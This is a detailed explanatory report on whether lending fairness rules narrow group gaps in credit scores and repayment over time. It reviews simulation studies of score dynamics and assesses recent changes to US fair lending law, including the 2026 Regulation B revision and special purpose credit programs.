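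Rateike and colleagues used a general-purpose solver that also handles nonlinear problems. It had only eight approval rates to find, four for each group, and took less than 10 seconds. For a problem this small, a policy maker can run the solver from many starting points. The linear form is more useful when there are many score bands, or when the solver finds no solution and the policy maker wants to know whether one exists.

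### One-off and lasting interventions

Suppose a government program lifts a third of B's low scorers into the high band, which raises B's high share from 62.5 to 75 percent. If the lender approves everyone, B's high share then follows this rule:

hₜ₊₁ = 0.25 + 0.6 hₜ

Each period, the excess over the long-run share shrinks by a factor of 0.6. It falls from 12.5 points to 7.5, then 4.5, then 2.7, and is about 1 point after five periods. The factor is 1 minus the combined chance of a score rising or falling (1 − 0.25 − 0.15), so a lift fades more slowly when scores change less often.

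Rateike and colleagues state the general result. If the convergence conditions hold, a one-off change to people's scores has no effect on the long-run distribution, however large it is. A lasting change to the transition probabilities can alter it. There are three ways to make one:

- **The lending policy π:** a lender changes whom it approves.
- **The transition rule g:** a scoring company changes how quickly scores recover, or refused applicants get advice on how to improve theirs.
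- **The repayment curve ℓ:** a government regulates the cost of credit, so that people with the same score repay more often.

In the example, changing the transition rule can equalize scores without lowering A's. If B's low scorers moved up after 90 percent of repaid loans instead of 50 percent, the share of B with high scores would reach 75 percent, but B's repayment rate would still be about 6 points below A's. Even if they moved up after every repaid loan, B's repayment rate would reach only 77 percent.

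A one-off lift can still be worthwhile. As it fades, it gives every 100 members of B a total of about 31 extra periods in the high band. It can also help during the transition to a fair long-run state. Rateike and colleagues simulated a subsidy that changed scores in the third period, starting from three populations. It brought two of them closer to equal opportunity, one of which was within the tolerance by the seventh period. It moved the other population further away and lengthened its path. All three ended up where they would have been without the subsidy.

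### What the simulations tested

The main simulations used the 2003 credit score data in four bands. The researchers found a policy that maximized profit at a cost of 0.8 while keeping the difference in equal opportunity to at most 1 percentage point. They then applied it unchanged for 200 periods.

The policy reached the target from every starting distribution tested, and was only slightly less profitable than a policy retrained every period without regard to fairness. Another policy, retrained every period with a heavy penalty for unfairness, met the target by approving everyone and lost money. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the retrained policies because, according to the appendix, they approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability above 50 percent, although a loan broke even only at 80 percent.

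The simulations tested neither the equal-score nor the equal-repayment target. The appendix with additional results covers only two policies, the one just described and one that maximizes the average repayment rate while the lender at least breaks even. The researchers tracked the repayment gap but did not constrain it. The gap stayed small under the equal-opportunity policy, which is encouraging but does not show what a policy designed to close it would do. In the 2023 workshop version, Rateike and colleagues put both targets in the main text but simulated the same two policies.

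A target that concerns only the state of the population can lead a lender to refuse people who would repay. In one simulation, the policy that maximized repayment gave loans to only about 40 percent of each group, although about 80 percent would have repaid. In another, where refused applicants worked to improve their scores, the policy refused every white applicant. It did so because the assumed transition rule gives refused white applicants a 43 percent chance of moving up one band each period, with no risk of default. I calculate from the published probabilities that 68 percent of a group that never got a loan would end up in the top band.

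The largest improvement came when the researchers kept the equal-opportunity policy but assumed that, from the third period on, refused applicants got advice on raising their scores. The share of likely repayers who got loans rose from about 81 to 94 percent. However, the assumed effect of the advice is very strong. Refused black applicants moved up a band 73 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for borrowers who repaid. In the published probabilities, white borrowers' chance of moving up after repaying also rises from 40 to 60 percent, so the advice may not account for the whole improvement.

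### The assumed transition rules

The researchers had to assume a transition rule, and their descriptions of it conflict. The main text says that a default leaves a person's score the same, while an appendix says that it lowers the score. The published matrices send 90 percent of defaulters to the lowest band, whatever band they started in. (For most of the rules, the probabilities add up to 100 percent only by column, although the text says to read them by row.)

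The difference changes the outcome of the two-band example. If a default left scores unchanged, nobody would ever leave the high band, so both groups would end up entirely in it and meet the equal-score target without any special policy. The repayment gap would be 5 points. Anyone reusing the results should follow the matrices, since the computations presumably used them.

The main simulation also assumes that black borrowers who repay move up a band 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for white borrowers who repay. The paper gives no evidence for this assumption, which helps close the score gap. The opposite assumption would create a gap. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) includes a lending simulation in which both groups start with the same scores but have different chances of moving up or down. With these different chances, scores don't stay equal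 unless the lending policy compensates.

The main simulation also makes a weak assumption about refusals. It leaves 90 percent of refused applicants in the same band and spreads the rest evenly across the other bands. *FairSense* (2025) points out that a refused applicant may apply elsewhere, and each application can add a "hard inquiry" to their credit file and lower their score. Wen and colleagues allow for a different harm, in which refused applicants turn to more expensive loans and become less able to repay later ones. If refusals lower scores, a policy that pulls group A down by refusing its members does more damage than in the two-band example.

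A policy maker could estimate the transition rule from past records instead of assuming it. Rateike and colleagues tested this on simulated histories based on data about 5,278 criminal defendants, with release on bail standing in for a loan. With the true rule, the policy's long-run equal-opportunity gap was 0.9 percentage points, within the tolerance of 1 point. With a rule estimated from past decisions, the gap was 7 points. Ten rounds of new data and updates reduced it to just over 1 point. A lender would have to wait for loans to be repaid in each round, so ten rounds could take decades.

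Time is a problem for the long-run approach in general. The model's periods have no fixed length, but if one period is a year, 200 periods are two centuries. In the simulations, approval and repayment rates still differed widely between the groups during the first 20 periods, which would be half a working life. The model also has a closed population, so nobody dies and no young adults join with no credit history. The path to the target may therefore matter more to real borrowers than the long-run distribution does.

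### The fixed repayment curve

The most questionable assumption for choosing between the two targets is that the repayment curve never changes. Rateike and colleagues assume that people who move to a new score immediately start repaying at the rate for that score. Valdrighi and colleagues make the same assumption in more recent work, where lending decisions affect later repayment only by changing people's features, such as their scores.

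Under this assumption, every increase in scores raises repayment. In the two-band example, lifting a third of B's low scorers into the high band would immediately raise B's repayment rate from 71.9 to 76.3 percent. But the evidence on deleted records and paused payments suggests that a higher score does little to make people repay. If the people who moved up still repaid only half the time, B's overall rate would stay at 71.9 percent, and repayment in its high band would fall from 85 to 79 percent. The lift would also fade faster, with 3.1 points left after one period instead of 7.5.

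The assumption is more reasonable when people raise their scores by repaying loans, because repayment is evidence of their reliability. But they may have been just as reliable before the loan, which only revealed it. In that case, the model correctly predicts who will repay but overestimates how much lending improves a group's repayment rate.

An appendix describes a variant that avoids this problem. In it, a person's underlying qualification changes over time, and the observed feature only reflects it. The example is school admissions, but the variant could also describe lending, with ability to repay as the qualification and credit score as the feature. Lending decisions would then affect ability, and scores would change as a result. If scores also reflected ability in the same way in both groups, the two targets would coincide. A policy maker who believes that scores mainly predict repayment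 should probably start from this version, although it requires estimating how a loan changes someone's ability to repay the next one, which is hard to do.

### When no policy meets the target

Sometimes a lender that has to break even cannot meet either target exactly and keep lending. Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, and that the lender always approves high scorers and has to break even at a cost of 0.8. Lending to B then loses money at any approval rate for low scorers, because the profit on those who rise to a high score never covers the losses on the loans that helped them rise. Lending to A is profitable, but if the groups' scores are equal, the lender loses almost four times as much on B as it earns on A. It can meet the equal-score target exactly only by refusing all low scorers, which eventually leaves nobody with a loan. It cannot meet the equal-repayment target under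 any policy.

Wen and colleagues proved that a fair policy always exists if fairness depends only on the decisions people get, as with demographic parity, because the lender can approve everyone at the same rate. The proof doesn't cover the equal-score and equal-repayment targets, which depend on the scores people end up with.

Rateike and colleagues argue that if their problem has no solution, no other method could find a policy that reaches the fair state and stays there under the same assumptions. This is correct, but a general-purpose solver can miss a solution to a nonlinear problem, so its failure to find a policy doesn't prove that none exists. For the linear version, a standard solver can prove that the constraints contradict each other. If the policy maker treats the tolerance ε as an unknown and minimizes it, the solver can also find the smallest tolerance that would work.

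That smallest tolerance is useful to know before announcing a target. In the two-band example, suppose that approval rates can't fall as scores rise and that A's repayment rate must not drop below 82.5 percent. The repayment gap then can't go below 10.6 points, even if the lender accepts losses. A policy maker who wants a smaller gap would have to change how scores move or how often people in B repay.

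## How common lending rules change the two gaps over time

Few lenders aim for an end state such as equal scores or equal repayment. The fairness rules that researchers study most, demographic parity and equal opportunity, restrict each round of approvals instead. In simulations, either rule can narrow or widen a gap, depending mostly on how the researchers assume a loan affects the borrower.

### Cutoffs and profits in a single period

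Hardt and colleagues used the 2003 credit score data to calculate the cutoffs that a profit-seeking lender would choose under five rules. They assumed that the lender breaks even on people with an 82 percent chance of keeping up with all their accounts, so a default costs it about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns.

| Rule | How the lender sets its cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
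| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% repay overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approves the same share of repayers in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Approves the same share of repayers, and the same share of defaulters, in each group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approves the same share of each group | 69.8% |

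Equal opportunity cost the lender 7 percent of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Its cutoffs lay between those of the other rules. Under maximum profit or a race-blind cutoff, black people who would have repaid were much less likely to get a loan than white people who would have repaid, while demographic parity reversed this gap.

Equalized odds is expensive for the lender because the credit score predicts repayment best for white people, and the rule stops the lender from using that extra accuracy. The rule also makes loans slightly harder to get for people of every race who would repay.

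Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a better incentive to predict repayment accurately. A lender that only maximizes profit may not find this worthwhile for a small group, and the group's good borrowers then bear the consequences of the lender's mistakes. Under equal opportunity the lender bears them, so it has a reason to collect better data.

The researchers counted a default on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan, because this showed the differences between the rules more clearly. So the percentages are not a forecast for a real lender. Neither gap changes within a single period, but approvals determine whose scores can rise or fall in the next period.

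### Average scores one period later

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, followed the same data one period further. They assumed that a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points, a default lowers it by 150, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. For someone who repays with probability ℓ, the average effect of a loan is then:

75ℓ − 150(1 − ℓ) = 225ℓ − 150

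A loan raises a person's credit score on average if they have more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs an 80 percent chance to break even. It therefore refuses some people whose scores would rise on average, but it never knowingly lends to people whose scores would fall on average. Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximizing lender can't lower a group's average score as long as it requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need for their scores to rise on average.

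Demographic parity can lower a group's average credit score because it may require loans to people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying. In the simulation, the population was 18 percent black and 82 percent white. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score. Maximum profit and equal opportunity had similar effects on the group, and neither lowered its average. When a default cost ten times the profit, the lender became so cautious that none of the rules lowered the average.

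The table illustrates this with the invented groups A and B from the three-band example, assuming that A makes up 82 percent of the population and that a default costs four times the profit on a repaid loan.

| Rule | Approved, A | Approved, B | Share of maximum profit | Change in A's average | Change in B's average | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 50% | 20% | 100% | +31.9 | +11.4 | +20.5 |
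| Equal opportunity | 50% | 43% | 88% | +31.9 | +8.0 | +23.9 |
| Demographic parity | 50% | 50% | 84% | +31.9 | +6.9 | +25.0 |

All three rules widen the score gap, because more of A's members get loans they are likely to repay. The two fairness rules widen it further because they extend lending to B's middle band, where 60 percent repay and a loan lowers the borrower's score by 15 points on average. If only 40 percent of that band repaid, demographic parity would lower B's average score by 6.6 points.

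Group sizes also matter. If A and B were the same size, the cheapest way to meet demographic parity would be to cut A's approval rate to 20 percent. The score gap would grow by only about 1 point, mostly because A's members would lose access to loans that help them.

Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to a disadvantaged group. Suppose that 30 percent of a minority group always repay and the other 70 percent repay one time in ten. In the majority group, half repay 90 percent of the time and half repay 70 percent of the time. A lender that requires at least an 80 percent chance of repayment approves 30 percent of the minority and 50 percent of the majority, but it approves 81 percent of the minority members who would repay and only 56 percent of the majority members who would. The cheapest way for the lender to equalize these last two rates is to approve about 21 percent of the minority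 group instead of 30. Liu and colleagues trace this result to high inequality within the disadvantaged group.

Fairness rules do better in this model if lenders underestimate the disadvantaged group's scores. These lenders start out approving too few of the group's members, so a rule that raises approvals is less likely to raise them too much.

Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct approach, in which the lender raises the disadvantaged group's average score as much as it can within a limit on lost profit. It would lend to people between the two-thirds and 80 percent marks but not to people below two-thirds. The lender would avoid the harm from demographic parity but ignore the other group's scores, so the score gap could still grow.

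### Why the same rule can narrow or widen the repayment gap

One period is too short to show a rule's long-term effects. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020), Zhang, Tu and colleagues modeled the repayment gap over many periods. In their model, each person either would or would not repay, and the credit score only reflects this. Loans and refusals change people's ability or willingness to repay, and their scores change as a result. This model fits the evidence better than one in which higher scores cause repayment, because the evidence is that scores mainly predict it.

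Let r(s) be the chance that a repayer in group s is still one in the next period, and n(s) the chance that a non-repayer becomes one. Both depend on whom the lender approves. The repayment rate then changes as follows:

Qₜ₊₁(s) = r(s) Qₜ(s) + n(s) [1 − Qₜ(s)]

If the rate settles down, it settles at n(s) / [n(s) + 1 − r(s)].

Zhang and colleagues consider that a loan may help people become or remain good borrowers, for example by paying for training, but may also reduce their motivation to improve, since they got the loan without having to. Economists have long worried about the second effect. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, argued that employers who have to hire equally from two groups may lower their standards for one of them, which weakens its members' incentive to acquire skills.

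One of the theorems covers groups that respond differently to loans but have the same scores among repayers and the same scores among non-repayers. Both fairness rules narrow the repayment gap if loans help, and both widen it if loans reduce motivation. (In either case the gap may also stay the same.)

A profit-seeking lender sets a stricter cutoff for the group with fewer repayers, because a given score is weaker evidence that someone in that group will repay. Equal opportunity requires the same cutoff for both groups, and demographic parity requires a lower one for the group with fewer repayers. Both rules shift loans toward that group, and the effect on the gap depends on how loans affect the people who receive them.

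A small example has two new groups, P and R. When loans help, 40 percent of P's non-repayers become repayers after a loan and 20 percent after a refusal. In R, the figures are 30 and 10 percent. In both groups, 90 percent of repayers remain repayers after a loan and 80 percent after a refusal. When loans reduce motivation, all the loan and refusal figures above are swapped.

The profit-seeking lender approves 90 percent of repayers and 40 percent of non-repayers in group P, but 70 and 20 percent in group R. Under equal opportunity, it approves 80 percent of repayers and 30 percent of non-repayers in both groups. The example keeps these approval rates fixed, whereas the lender in the original model adjusts its cutoffs as repayment changes.

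| Effect of a loan | Rule | Repayment rate, P | Repayment rate, R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people repay | Maximum profit | 71.8% | 51.9% | 19.9 points |
| Helps people repay | Equal opportunity | 68.4% | 57.1% | 11.3 points |
| Reduces motivation | Maximum profit | 62.7% | 60.5% | 2.3 points |
| Reduces motivation | Equal opportunity | 65.4% | 57.1% | 8.2 points |

The theorem's assumption about scores also ties the two gaps together. Let G₁(x) be the share of repayers at score x and G₀(x) the share of non-repayers. If these are the same in both groups, then:

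μ(x|P) − μ(x|R) = [Q(P) − Q(R)] [G₁(x) − G₀(x)]

The score gap is then proportional to the repayment gap, so a rule that closes one closes the other. But this requires repayers in both groups to have the same scores, and in the United States they don't. Bakker and colleagues found a 75-point difference between the credit scores of black and white people who went on to pay on time. A policy maker therefore can't assume that the two gaps will move together.

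Zhang and colleagues show that when scores differ in this way, two groups can reach equal repayment rates under a lender that only maximizes profit, and that either fairness rule would then make those rates unequal. A policy maker should therefore be cautious about adding a rule on approvals if the groups already repay at equal rates.

The researchers also work out when a lender can equalize repayment by choosing a separate cutoff for each group. When loans help, P's long-run repayment rate can be anywhere from 50 percent, if the lender refuses everyone, to 80 percent, if it approves everyone. R's range is 33 to 75 percent. The ranges overlap, so suitable cutoffs can equalize repayment at any rate from 50 to 75 percent. If the ranges did not overlap, no cutoffs would work, and the policy maker would have to change how people respond to decisions. (The published formula gives the odds of not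 repaying, although the text treats the result as a repayment rate.)

Zhang and colleagues then simulated black and white borrowers using the 2003 data and assumed that loans help borrowers. When both groups responded to decisions in the same way, demographic parity generally brought their repayment rates close together. Equal opportunity was less reliable, and it increased inequality in some cases where borrowers who would have repaid but were refused loans were likely to stop being good borrowers. The gap was larger when black borrowers had a lower chance than white borrowers of becoming or remaining repayers, whether or not their loans were approved.

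The researchers support their assumption that loans help by citing studies in which training and leadership within groups of borrowers improved repayment, but those studies are better evidence for training than for loans. In the trials described earlier, forgiving medical debt slightly increased unpaid bills, and credit-builder loans led some people to miss payments on other loans. None of these trials tested ordinary loan approvals, so it is still uncertain whether approvals help or hurt borrowers.

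A repayment rate may also never settle. In a separate test with data on criminal defendants, Zhang and colleagues tried 125 transition rules in which approval reduces motivation. For 29 percent of these rules, the rates kept rising and falling. A policy maker who checked such a population only once could measure the gap when it was unusually small or large.

### Lenders that judge one group less accurately

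*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (Williams and Kolter, 2019) reaches a more optimistic result, but only for a lender that judges both groups equally well. In its model, each person has a probability of repaying, and a group's average probability changes after every round of lending. People who get loans move the next average toward their own repayment rate, reduced slightly to reflect the harm from defaults, while people who don't get loans move it toward a low fixed value (20 percent in the main example).

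A lender that only considers the current round uses the same cutoff for both groups, and their averages eventually meet without any fairness rule. A lender that plans ahead can keep the averages apart, because it may accept losses on a group now if the group's repayment will improve enough to make up for them later. In the example, the lender makes this investment in a group that starts with an average of at least 76 percent, and the average rises to 97.6 percent. The lender does not make this investment in a group that starts lower, and that group's average ends at 61.7 percent.

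Williams and Kolter prove that adding any of the common fairness rules makes the groups converge. They assume that both groups respond to loans and refusals in the same way and differ only in where they start. They also argue that the two averages must meet because each moves past the other's position, but in a model with separate rounds the averages could jump past each other without meeting.

The groups' averages do not converge if the lender makes larger errors about one group. Suppose two identical groups have repayment probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and the lender tries to approve everyone above 80 percent. If it has perfect information about one group, the people it approves there repay 90 percent of the time. If errors reduce this to 78 percent in the other group, the averages after one round are 33.8 and 31.4 percent, a gap that did not exist before. Williams and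 Kolter prove that no fairness rule closes such a gap, except in a few special cases.

This is the more realistic case, since Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores were less accurate for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. But the result depends on the model. Williams and Kolter note that groups could become equal despite different errors in earlier work by Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro.

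The model also imposes a large penalty on people without loans. In the example, both averages started at 50 percent and fell to about a third in one round, because the 80 percent of people whom the lender refused moved toward a repayment rate of 20 percent. Real refusals are unlikely to do nearly this much damage. This penalty favors any rule that gives more loans to the worse-off group.

The two researchers also ran the model on the 2003 data without estimation errors. With no fairness rule, repayment improved greatly among white borrowers and stagnated among black borrowers. Equal opportunity improved repayment in both groups, while a race-blind cutoff left both worse off. Demographic parity first lowered repayment among white borrowers but eventually left both groups better off. Liu and colleagues' model stops after one period, so temporary harm like this looks the same as permanent harm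 in it.

### Policies that look further ahead

A lender or regulator could also make reducing the long-run gap part of a computer program's training objective. Yin, Raab and colleagues did this in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023) using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions and learns from the results. The program was not given advance information about how people would respond. In the simulated populations, more successful behavior became more common, following a rule from evolutionary game theory.

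In one experiment, the researchers fitted the population to census data on income and simulated it for 150 rounds from 16 starting points. Programs that considered only the current round pushed the groups' qualification rates apart, even when they were penalized for violating demographic parity. One of them also violated demographic parity increasingly over time. The programs that planned ahead brought both groups to high qualification rates.

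Another experiment comes closest to testing the equal-repayment target. The researchers limited the difference in qualification rates itself, which a program that accounts for only the current round can't control. In this population, higher approval rates made people less qualified, as in the case where loans reduce motivation. Two planning programs still brought the groups to equal qualification rates, but they made fewer correct approvals as a result.

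The result is promising, but the population was artificial and "qualified" did not mean repaying a loan. The programs also trained on many simulated populations, each with a fresh start, while a regulator has only one population and would have to make its early mistakes on real borrowers.

Planning ahead can also change how much fairness costs the lender. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when a fairer policy is also better for the lender once people's scores have responded to it. They adapt Liu and colleagues' model of score changes.

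A lender that gains $1 on a repaid loan and loses $4 on a default expects to lose 5 cents on a loan to someone with a 79 percent chance of repaying. If repayment raises the person's score enough to bring their chance of repaying to 84 percent, the lender expects to earn 20 cents on the next loan. The person has a 79 percent chance of repaying the first loan, so the second is worth about 16 cents in advance. This exceeds the 5-cent expected loss, so lending slightly below the break-even point is profitable on average over two periods.

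In simulations with the 2003 data, Valdrighi and colleagues found that policies with only a small weight on fairness did worse in this way than fairer ones. This held for a wider range of weights when repayments raised scores more relative to how much defaults lowered them. However, the argument requires that a person's chance of repaying rises with their score. If the loan only revealed how reliable the person already was, their chance would still be 79 percent and the lender would lose money twice.

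The paper also warns against judging a policy by how accurate the lender's decisions become, because harm to borrowers can increase that accuracy. If lending harms a group so much that almost none of its members can repay, the lender makes few errors by refusing them all.

Lending that changes repayment could remove the conflict between calibration and balance, which arises only when the groups' repayment rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Somerstep and colleagues showing that the effects of decisions on a population can make common fairness measures compatible. They also cite simulations by D'Amour and colleagues (2020) as evidence that imposing a rule in every round may not keep outcomes fair over the whole period.

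### People who never get a loan or stop applying

The averages in these models don't show how loans are distributed within a group. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a lending simulator that follows individuals. In the simulator, a repaid loan adds to a person's wealth, and people become less likely to apply if lenders keep refusing their group. The paper compares equal opportunity with a rule that aims for equal average wealth.

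Under equal opportunity, between 15 and 26 percent of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. The lender met the rule early and then behaved much like one that only maximized profit. Under the best version of the equal-wealth rule, the wealth gap closed, nearly everyone got a loan at some point, and the lender kept about two-thirds of its maximum profit.

If a fifth of each group never gets a loan, those people can fall further behind without creating a gap between the groups. Neither the equal-score nor the equal-repayment target would reveal this. A policy maker who cares about these people should also track how many in each group have gone several years without an approval.

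Falling application rates can also hide a disparity between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people who would repay a loan. All of them apply in the first group, but only 600 apply in the second. If the lender approves 80 percent of the applicants who would repay in each group, it satisfies equal opportunity among applicants but lends to 800 good borrowers in the first group and 480 in the second.

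The simulator probably makes generous lending look better than it is. Borrowers lose nothing by defaulting in this model, so a loan can only help them or leave them where they were. Each person's chance of default also stays fixed in the experiments. The results therefore concern wealth and access to loans, but can't show whether either rule would make people more likely to repay.

### Which gap narrowed, and under which assumptions

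| Study | Rule | Gap measured | Result | Assumed effect of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Demographic parity | Scores | Can lower the disadvantaged group's average | A default costs twice what a repayment adds, and a refusal changes nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Demographic parity or equal opportunity | Repayment | Narrows or widens | Loans either help people repay or reduce motivation |
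| Williams and Kolter | Any common fairness rule | Repayment | Closes if the lender judges both groups equally well | Refusals do severe damage |
| Yin and colleagues | Direct limit on the gap, with planning | Qualification | Narrows | Behavior that pays off spreads |
| Palit and colleagues | Equal average wealth | Wealth | Closes | Repaid loans add wealth, and defaults cost borrowers nothing |

The case for using these rules to narrow the repayment gap is weak, though stronger than the case for using them to narrow the score gap. Every study that found a narrower repayment or qualification gap simulated how people respond to lending decisions, rather than observing real borrowers before and after a lender adopted the rule.

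The results for scores depend just as heavily on assumptions. Liu and colleagues give no evidence for their figures of 75 and 150 points. The next table shows how much the score gap between groups A and B would grow in one period under other figures. The last row combines the New York Fed's estimates for people who fell behind on student loans with a smaller gain after repayment, guessed at 20 points.

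| Gain after repayment | Loss after default | Maximum profit | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 points | 150 points | +20.5 | +23.9 | +25.0 |
| 75 points | 75 points | +21.2 | +17.8 | +16.7 |
| 20 points | 74 to 177 points | +4.2 | +14.1 | +17.4 |

Halving the penalty for default reverses the ranking of the three rules on the score gap. Demographic parity moves from worst to best because a loan to B's middle band now raises the borrower's score on average. With the figures in the last row, demographic parity is the worst again and lowers B's average score by about 12 points.

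Assuming both groups respond to decisions in the same way also makes a rule look more effective, because the groups then differ mainly in where they start, and that difference can fade over time. But in the simulation from *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, groups that started with identical scores diverged because they had different chances of moving up or down.

A policy maker could replace much of this guesswork with data. Many lenders use a score cutoff, and people just above it are very similar to people just below it. Comparing their scores and missed payments over the next few years, separately for each group, would show how approval affects people near the cutoff. A modest change in lending rules would affect these people first. The comparison would be much less informative about people far below the cutoff, so a lender would need to approve some of them at random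 before making a larger change.

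## What lending law allows a policy maker to aim for

No US or EU law requires groups to have equal credit scores or equal repayment rates, and none prohibits a policy maker from aiming for either. The law does restrict the methods for reaching these goals. In many of the formal models, a lender approves people with the same score at different rates depending on their group, which is generally illegal in the United States if the groups are defined by race or sex.

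### Separate rules for each group

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers every kind of credit and prohibits discrimination by, among other things, race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other loans tied to a home. It leaves out age and marital status but includes disability and having children.

Both laws prohibit disparate treatment, which means basing a lending decision on a protected characteristic. *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All* (2022), by Meursault, Moulton and colleagues at the Philadelphia Fed, notes that the ban generally applies even if the lender wants to favor people who have suffered discrimination. A lender therefore can't set a lower cutoff for black applicants.

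A lender can't use race in a credit score. Regulation B, most recently amended by the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), contains the detailed rules under ECOA. Age is the only protected characteristic that a credit scoring system may use as a variable, and it may not count against an elderly applicant. A policy maker who compares age groups therefore has slightly more freedom than one who compares races. Black, Bogen and colleagues point out in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) that fair lending law does not cover companies that only sell scores, but a lender that used race-adjusted scores would still be responsible for its own decisions.

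The ban can also protect a disadvantaged group. In the three-band example, a lender that requires a 62 percent chance of repayment would, without the ban, approve A's middle band, where 70 percent repay, and refuse B's, where 60 percent do. Under the ban, it has to treat the two alike. If the groups are the same size, 65 percent of the whole band repay, so the lender approves both.

### What a common rule does to each target

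A rule that ignores group membership can meet both targets if the groups differ only in their initial credit scores. Suppose A and B have the same repayment curve and the same transition rule. Because the lending policy is now π(x) instead of π(x,s), nothing in the transition formula depends on the group, and scores in both groups change in the same way. If the convergence conditions hold, the groups end up with the same score distribution and the same repayment rate, however far apart they began. The law's only possible drawback for the policy maker in this case is that reaching the targets may take longer.

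If the curves differ, applying the same rule to both groups usually closes neither gap. The table uses the earlier two-band example, in which B repays less often than A in each band. The lender approves every high scorer and the same share of low scorers in both groups.

| Low scorers approved | Long-run gap in high-score share | Long-run repayment gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 points | 10.6 points |
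| 50% | 14.5 points | 12.1 points |
| 10% | 8.8 points | 11.9 points |
| 0% | 0 points | 10.0 points |

Stricter lending at first widens both gaps, and the score gap closes only when nobody gets a loan.

The two policies that met the targets in this example approved all of B's low scorers but only 56 percent of A's under one policy and 22 percent under the other. If A and B are racial groups, both policies are illegal. The lawful way to close both gaps is to raise B's repayment curve to A's level and then lend to everyone on the same terms. A lending rule alone can't raise the curve.

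### Neutral rules with unequal effects

A rule that ignores race can still exclude far more people of one race than another. For almost 50 years, Regulation B treated such a disparity as a possible violation of ECOA under an "effects test", also known as disparate-impact liability. A lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Even this test did not require equal scores, because a lender could defend a score that predicted repayment if no less harmful alternative worked as well.

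The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Under its new official interpretation, neutral criteria violate ECOA only if they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis.

The word "advantaging" could create legal risk for a policy maker with an explicit racial target. Suppose a lender relaxes its rules for people with few credit accounts. The change seems legally safe if the lender made it because these people are often better risks than their scores suggest. But if its records show that it chose the criterion as a stand-in for race, a regulator could call the same rule an intentional proxy. It is not yet clear how courts will treat a lender with both motives.

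The new rule also doesn't settle what ECOA itself means. The CFPB argues that the law's text contains no language about effects, although it acknowledges that congressional reports from the 1970s supported the effects test. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, but Black and colleagues say that courts have consistently found that ECOA covers disparate impact.

Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed the first in May 2026. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the CFPB may well win there. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League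 and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second on October 29. Until a court rules otherwise, lenders have to follow the revised Regulation B.

Mortgage lenders still face liability for unequal effects, known as disparate impact, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the act, proposed deleting its disparate impact regulation and leaving the matter to the courts (HUD, 2026). In August, HUD still described this as a proposal. Deleting the regulation would not overturn the ruling, but borrowers may have to rely more on private lawsuits. HUD decided in September 2025 to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

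State law can be stricter than federal law, and every state except Mississippi has its own statutes on credit discrimination. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. NCLC opposes the federal changes and represents the plaintiffs in the second lawsuit. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. So a national lender that stopped testing for unequal effects would take a risk, even on car loans and credit cards.

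### Special purpose credit programs

ECOA's ban on separate rules has one large exception. A special purpose credit program can reserve loans for a disadvantaged class, and for decades a bank could define that class by race or sex. Doing so was the most direct lawful way to lend to different groups on different terms.

The 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a special purpose credit program. They can still use other protected characteristics, such as religion or age, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise be unable to get the loan because of that characteristic. The lender must also explain in a written plan why a program open to everyone could not meet the same need. NCLC expects these conditions to eliminate for-profit programs in practice. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program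 Guidelines* reports that in June the CFPB also withdrew its 2020 guidance on how to set up such a program, calling it "now outdated".

A less prominent change matters more for equal repayment. A program could once serve people who would probably have been refused credit or offered worse terms, but now it can serve only people who would not get the credit at all. A bank therefore can't use such a program to give a group cheaper loans and see whether fewer of its members default. It could still lower rates for randomly chosen borrowers from every group, as suggested earlier.

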